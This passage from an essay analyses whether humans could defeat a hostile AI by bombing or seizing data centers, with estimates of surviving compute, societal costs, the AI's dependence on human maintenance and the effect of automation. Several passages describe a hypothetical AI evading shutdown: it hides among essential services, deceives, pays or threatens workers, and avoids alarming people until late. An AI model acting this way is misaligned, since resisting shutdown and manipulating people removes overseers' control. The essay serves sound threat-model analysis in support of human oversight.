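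The plan's main weakness is that governments would have to agree to it. A government that doubted the danger, or hoped to use the AI for itself, might keep its chip factories running while others closed theirs. China's chip production is small by world standards, but Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia alone has enough compute to run about 5,000 copies of Kimi K3.

### What could survive

Suppose strikes and shutdowns removed 99 percent of the world's AI compute, which is far more than an attacker could achieve by hitting only the known sites. About 380,000 H100-equivalents would be left. If the AI controlled all of them and needed as many as Kimi K3 did in the user's test:

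copies = 380,000 / 16 ≈ 24,000

simultaneous jobs = 24,000 × 54 ≈ 1.3 million

This is an upper limit, because people would hold most of the surviving machines and many could not be linked closely enough to run a large model. With a tenth of what was left, the AI could still run about 130,000 jobs at once. If it were ten times as large as Kimi K3 and correspondingly slower, it could run about 13,000.

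Training a successor would be disrupted more, because methods for training over slow links between distant sites are unproven for the largest models. After a loss on this scale, a hostile AI might have to rely for years on the abilities it already had.

Whether 130,000 jobs would be enough to win depends on what the AI is trying to do. They could probably do a lot of damage through fraud, hacking and persuasion, but killing everyone is much harder. In an earlier RAND study, Vermeer and two colleagues looked at how an AI might cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or greenhouse gases. According to The Sociable, they thought the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Vermeer concluded in Scientific American's *Could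 AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to cause.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would have no need to hurry, since people who had lost control would probably never get it back. This is a good answer if people have already lost control for good. It is weaker if people know about the AI and have just removed most of its computers, because they are still hunting it and delay may help them. Whatever survived of the AI would have to grow again while people controlled the supply of chips.

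Even so, nobody knows how much computing power a hostile AI would need to remain dangerous. That depends on how capable each copy is, and K2-Horizon shows that the hardware needed for a given ability is decreasing. A group of surviving computers that would be harmless running today's models might be dangerous running models developed a few years from now.

### What people would lose

The computers themselves would be the smaller part of the cost. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the world's 38 million H100-equivalents would need about 32,000 megawatts. On Epoch AI's assumptions, replacing data centers with that much capacity would cost about $1.2 trillion, roughly 1 percent of annual world output, which people would willingly pay to survive.

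Losing the services that run on the computers would be much worse. Google's London outage and the strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites disrupted banks, hospitals and government agencies even though most other data centers were still working. After a worldwide campaign to destroy data centers, customers might have no working ones to move to.

If data centers were bombed, banks could lose track of payments, and shops might have trouble ordering food. Hospitals can work on paper for a while, but they would treat fewer patients, and some people would die as a result. Armies would lose part of their communications and intelligence just as other countries were deciding whether the explosions were the start of a war. The damage would be worst in the countries that had moved the most into the cloud.

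Attackers could reduce the harm by choosing their targets. A campus built for AI training holds few bank records, so destroying it would mostly hurt its owner and the users of its models. But five large companies own most of the world's AI compute, and several of them also run the cloud services that everyone else uses. Their accelerators often share buildings, power supplies or networks with ordinary servers. A hostile AI could also move to sites that people could not bear to lose. Even an AI with a shallow understanding of strategy could choose a hospital's cloud provider over an isolated campus.

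Vermeer proposes that an electromagnetic pulse attack must weaken the AI more than it weakens people's ability to fight it, a test that also applies to bombing. People would need communications and electricity for that fight, and they might also need their own AI. Vermeer points out that programs designed to hunt a hostile AI could have whole data centers to run on, while the hostile AI might have only the machines it could break into. People would lose this advantage if they destroyed the large data centers first.

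Taking back control of a data center is usually better than destroying it. If people still hold the building, they can cut its connections, switch it off, erase the machines and later use them against the AI. Destruction makes more sense for a site they can't reach.

### How long an AI could last without people

An AI depends on people far more than people depend on any one AI. Workers run the power stations, repair the cooling systems, replace broken parts and make new chips. If they all stopped, the AI would have only as long as its shortest-lived essential supply:

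time left = the shortest of the times that power, cooling and chips would last

The accelerators would probably last longest. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, an AI that needed 16 H200s and started with 32 would have enough for a little more than seven years. If it started with 380,000, it would still have 16 after more than a century at the same rate, but the real time would be far shorter because old chips fail more often than new ones. An AI with many accelerators could lose most of them and keep running, as long as it had some way to swap the parts.

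Power would run out much sooner. Many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and operators have to keep balancing electricity supply against demand. Without deliveries and operators, large parts of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Backup generators would then run until their tanks were empty. Hydroelectric dams and solar panels need less attention and might keep some sites going for months or years, until a storm or a worn-out part stopped them. Cooling would be a problem too, since pumps break and filters clog. These are rough guesses, because nobody has tried running a modern grid without people.

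A small installation with its own solar panels and batteries could keep running longer than a data center campus. But a few copies of a model on a neglected server, with no way to repair anything, would be far from winning a war.

An AI that destroyed human society today would probably destroy itself soon afterward. That gives a well-informed AI a strong reason to avoid starting a nuclear war or killing or disabling the people who keep it running, but no reason to obey them. A hostile AI could keep power stations and chip plants running by paying, deceiving or threatening people, and most of the workers might never know whom they were working for.

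People can use a hostile AI's dependence on them against it only if they recognize the threat and act together. If half the world's data center operators cut the power and the other half don't, the AI can move its work to the machines that are still running. An AI that depends on people therefore has good reason to avoid frightening them, and it may seem useful until late.

### How automation would change the answer

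Vermeer's paper assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintainers. Such an AI would be harder to stop than one that relied on people for electricity and repairs, though how much harder depends on which jobs machines can do.

The easiest step would be automating the maintenance of data centers. If robots could replace failed accelerators, pumps and power supplies from a warehouse of spare parts, people could no longer stop the AI just by refusing to work, at least while the electricity lasted. Automating power stations and their fuel supply would extend that time from weeks to years. The AI would then be limited by its stock of spare parts and the age of its chips. It might last a decade or two, which is long enough to do terrible harm and perhaps to solve the remaining problems.

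Making new chips would be the hardest step. To replace 9 percent of 380,000 accelerators a year, an AI would have to make only about 34,000 H100-equivalents, well under 1 percent of current annual production. But it couldn't shrink a fab in the same proportion. To make even one advanced chip, it would need a complete set of tools, the pure gases and chemicals they use, and someone to make spare parts for the tools. ASML's machines alone depend on many specialized suppliers. The AI could settle for older, simpler chips, but then it would need more of them and more electricity to do the same work.

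An AI could not become fully independent of people until a large part of industry, from mines to clean rooms, was automated. Companies would do much of this work themselves, since robots that repair data centers or run fabs would save them money. Each step would look like ordinary progress, and an AI could become independent without anyone intending it.

Automation would also make physical attacks less effective. Today an attacker can expect a damaged data center to wait for people to make and install new parts. Robots working around the clock could shorten that wait, and an AI that controlled its own factories could build new sites as fast as its materials allowed. People would have to attack more often to keep the sites closed, and they would also have to find and strike the factories.

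Governments could slow this loss of leverage by keeping people in charge of a few essentials, such as the power supply to large data centers and the production of AI chips. The controls would have to be physical, because a capable AI might get around software controls. They would also have to stay in place even when they seemed pointless and expensive, which is hard for companies whose competitors are removing theirs.
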